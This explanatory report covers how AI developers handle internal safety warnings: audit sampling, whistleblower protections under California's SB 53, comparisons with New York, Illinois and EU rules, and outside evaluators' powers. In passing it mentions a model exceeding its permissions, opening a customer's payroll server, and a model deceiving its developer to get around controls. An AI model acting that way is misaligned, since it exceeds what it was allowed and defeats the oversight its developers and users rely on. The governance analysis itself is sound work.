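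Internal auditors can check whether the company's rules for handling warnings work in practice without having to decide whether a model is safe. For instance, an auditor could pick 20 of last year's warnings at random and check whether each one reached a decision owner and got an answer by the deadline, and whether anyone did the follow-up.

A sample of 20 warnings would almost certainly include an unanswered one if a quarter of all warnings went unanswered, but it would miss the problem about 36% of the time if only one in 20 did. The auditor should therefore also look at every warning about the most serious risks.

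Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to better fraud prevention, stronger internal controls and lower perceived risk, but he knows of no study of its benefits at AI developers. He warns that internal audit can be captured by senior managers, slows work down and depends on auditors who can recognise bad practice. A lack of skill may be the hardest of these problems to fix in AI. An auditor who doesn't understand hacking tests can confirm that the testers filed their report on time, but not that the tests were any good. Auditors also can't trace a spoken warning that nobody wrote down.

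### A protected channel

A warning may concern the person who is supposed to receive it, so staff also need a way to report it to someone else. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to have an anonymous reporting channel. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the company must send the person who reported a danger a monthly update on its investigation and actions. At least once a quarter, it must also show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors, except any accused in them. These rules amount to a legal duty to respond, but only to reports of the gravest risks or of violations of SB 53 itself.

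Anonymity is hard to keep in a small team. If only three people saw the records of the six bad runs, the head of products can probably guess who reported them. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that fear of retaliation has often kept American officials from using dissent channels, and that retaliation has occasionally happened even though most agencies forbid it. Quarterly reports can also be too slow. If a launch is three weeks away, the report can reach directors long after it.

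### When no answer comes

An employee whose warning gets no answer can persist, escalate, report outside the company, or leave.

Persisting is the least risky option. The tester can send the memo again with any new evidence, ask for a reply by a set date, and say what she will do if none comes. She may get a reputation as a nuisance, but the larger risk is that polite reminders use up the time left to act, as they nearly did at the network company.

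An assessor who goes over her manager's head can get quick results, but she may lose her job, as OceanGate's inspector did. She is safer if several colleagues sign the warning, because the company will find it harder to treat it as one difficult employee's complaint. She should keep the exchange in writing, but on the company's own systems, because taking confidential files home could give the company a separate, legitimate reason to fire her.

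Before reporting outside the company, an employee needs to know which disclosures the law protects. SB 53 protects disclosures to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with the evaluator METR. Someone who took the same concern to the attorney general would have had stronger legal protection, although other laws might protect a wider range of disclosures.

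The protection in SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, so a model that opens one customer's payroll server falls far below the threshold.

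But the law also requires a large developer to comply with its own safety framework, so an employee can be protected for reporting a breach of it. She can report a breach if the framework says "we will not release a model that exceeds its permissions in 5 of 50 runs" and the company releases one anyway, but probably not if the framework says only "we may consider delaying". Employees therefore have a personal interest in whether their company's promises are specific.

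If the company punishes her and she sues, she has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can make temporary orders before the trial, and in doing so must consider whether the company's conduct is frightening other staff. These protections are strong in law, but a lawsuit is slow, and she should see a lawyer before she reports anything.

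An assessor who resigns avoids taking part in something she thinks is wrong, and her departure may attract attention if she is well known. But she loses her income, her access to the evidence and her chance to object next time. Before leaving, she should make sure a director has the warning in writing, because her successor may never hear of it.

### What the law requires

The new laws mostly apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The laws probably wouldn't cover the network company.

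| Law or code | Dates | Documents it requires | How far it reaches internal decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Safety framework, a report with each new model, and summaries of risks from internal use | The developer must follow its own framework, and must protect and update staff who report dangers |
| EU code of practice | Published in July 2025, voluntary | Framework and model reports for the EU's AI Office | Signatories promise to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable |
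| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California | The developer must follow its own framework |
| Illinois's SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Much the same as California, plus an auditor's report | An outside auditor checks compliance and whether senior staff have enough power |

SB 53 was enacted on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. It requires a company to publish how it reviews risk assessments when it decides whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The company must then follow the process it published, but it does not have to accept its safety staff's advice.

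If safety staff can get the duty to answer warnings written into the framework, ignoring a warning breaks the law. The maximum fine is $1 million, only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, so the publicity would probably do more harm.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether the company has followed its framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that skipped a safety review but claimed to have done a full one could be breaking this rule. It is less clear whether a company would break it by truthfully describing its review but leaving out the head of safety's objection.

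Before California passed SB 53, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed AI laws in the United States and the EU and found that most used "deploy" in a way that could cover internal use. SB 53 defines the word more narrowly, so that a company deploys a model only by making it available to outsiders, and it covers internal use separately. Every three months, large developers must normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders won't see them.

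It is unclear whether an incident like the Hugging Face breach would have to be reported in California. Most of the state's criteria for a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

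The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. On paper, it constrains decisions the most, because signatories promise to develop, sell or use a model only if they find its severe risks acceptable. But each company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable, so a careless one can keep this promise by setting lax criteria. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against staff who report severe risks to the authorities.

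New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). It closely follows California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report a critical incident, rather than 15 days, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The State Senate's amending bill also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to carry out the law, but has no sections on whistleblowers or audits. New York's law therefore does the least of the three state laws for someone whose warning has gone unanswered.

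Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies as the notable difference from the other two states. The governor signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result.

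The auditor gets access to whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, and reports whether the developer has substantially complied. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". No other requirement in the three state laws comes as close to testing whether a safety function has real power. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

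An auditor could apply that clause well by asking for every warning from the past year and the response to each, or badly by checking only that someone has the title of head of safety. The required audit also doesn't cover the staff reporting channel, which is in a different section of the act. Illinois copies California's anonymous channel and monthly updates, but not its rule on the burden of proof.

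### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on what they called super intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

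The accord and the Illinois law both rely on outside auditors. In Illinois, a developer that fails to hire one can be fined up to $1 million, and more for a second violation. A company that ignores the accord risks embarrassment and the president's displeasure. The accord's advantage is that companies could bring in auditors more than a year before Illinois requires them to.

### Evaluators who can look but not stop

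Anthropic modelled its plan to embed outside evaluators on bank supervision, in which government officials work inside a bank. OpenAI promised to match the plan and has partly done so. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the plan leaves out what makes bank supervisors effective. A bank can't stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it. The supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, in steps everyone knows in advance, and can ultimately take action such as freezing a product or blocking a dividend. An evaluator who works inside an AI company and has the right to publish has none of these protections or powers. When their paper appeared in October, they could find no AI company that had said who outside the company could stop anything.

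One proposal is for AI companies to pay evaluators from a shared fund run by an independent body. A contract would let an outside supervisor stop a few listed actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of ability or letting agents work outside a sealed environment. The proposal cites a precedent from before the United States had a central bank, when banks in New York let their shared clearing house examine them, publish its findings and expel those that failed.

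Independent evaluators can be useful even if they can't stop a company, just as financial auditors are useful to investors without having that power. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has argued for getting the engineering right inside the companies and letting independent evaluators ask the questions, as auditors do. The right to publish also gives evaluators some influence, because a company that plans to launch despite a bad report has to expect its customers to read it.

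But Arthur Andersen approved Enron's books while Enron was paying it millions, even though auditors work under laws that punish companies for false accounts. Banks take their supervisors' warnings seriously partly because supervisors could use stronger powers, though they rarely use the strongest. The critics are probably right that the right to publish is too weak for a decision that nobody can undo, such as releasing a model's weights. They admit that a company could withdraw from their contract or move the work elsewhere if stopping would set it back years, so they think lasting oversight will need a law.

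OpenAI could strengthen its evaluators' position by letting them send findings directly to its board's Safety and Security Committee, which can already halt a release, and requiring the committee to answer in writing before the launch. The evaluators still couldn't stop a release themselves, but the committee would have to explain any decision not to halt it.
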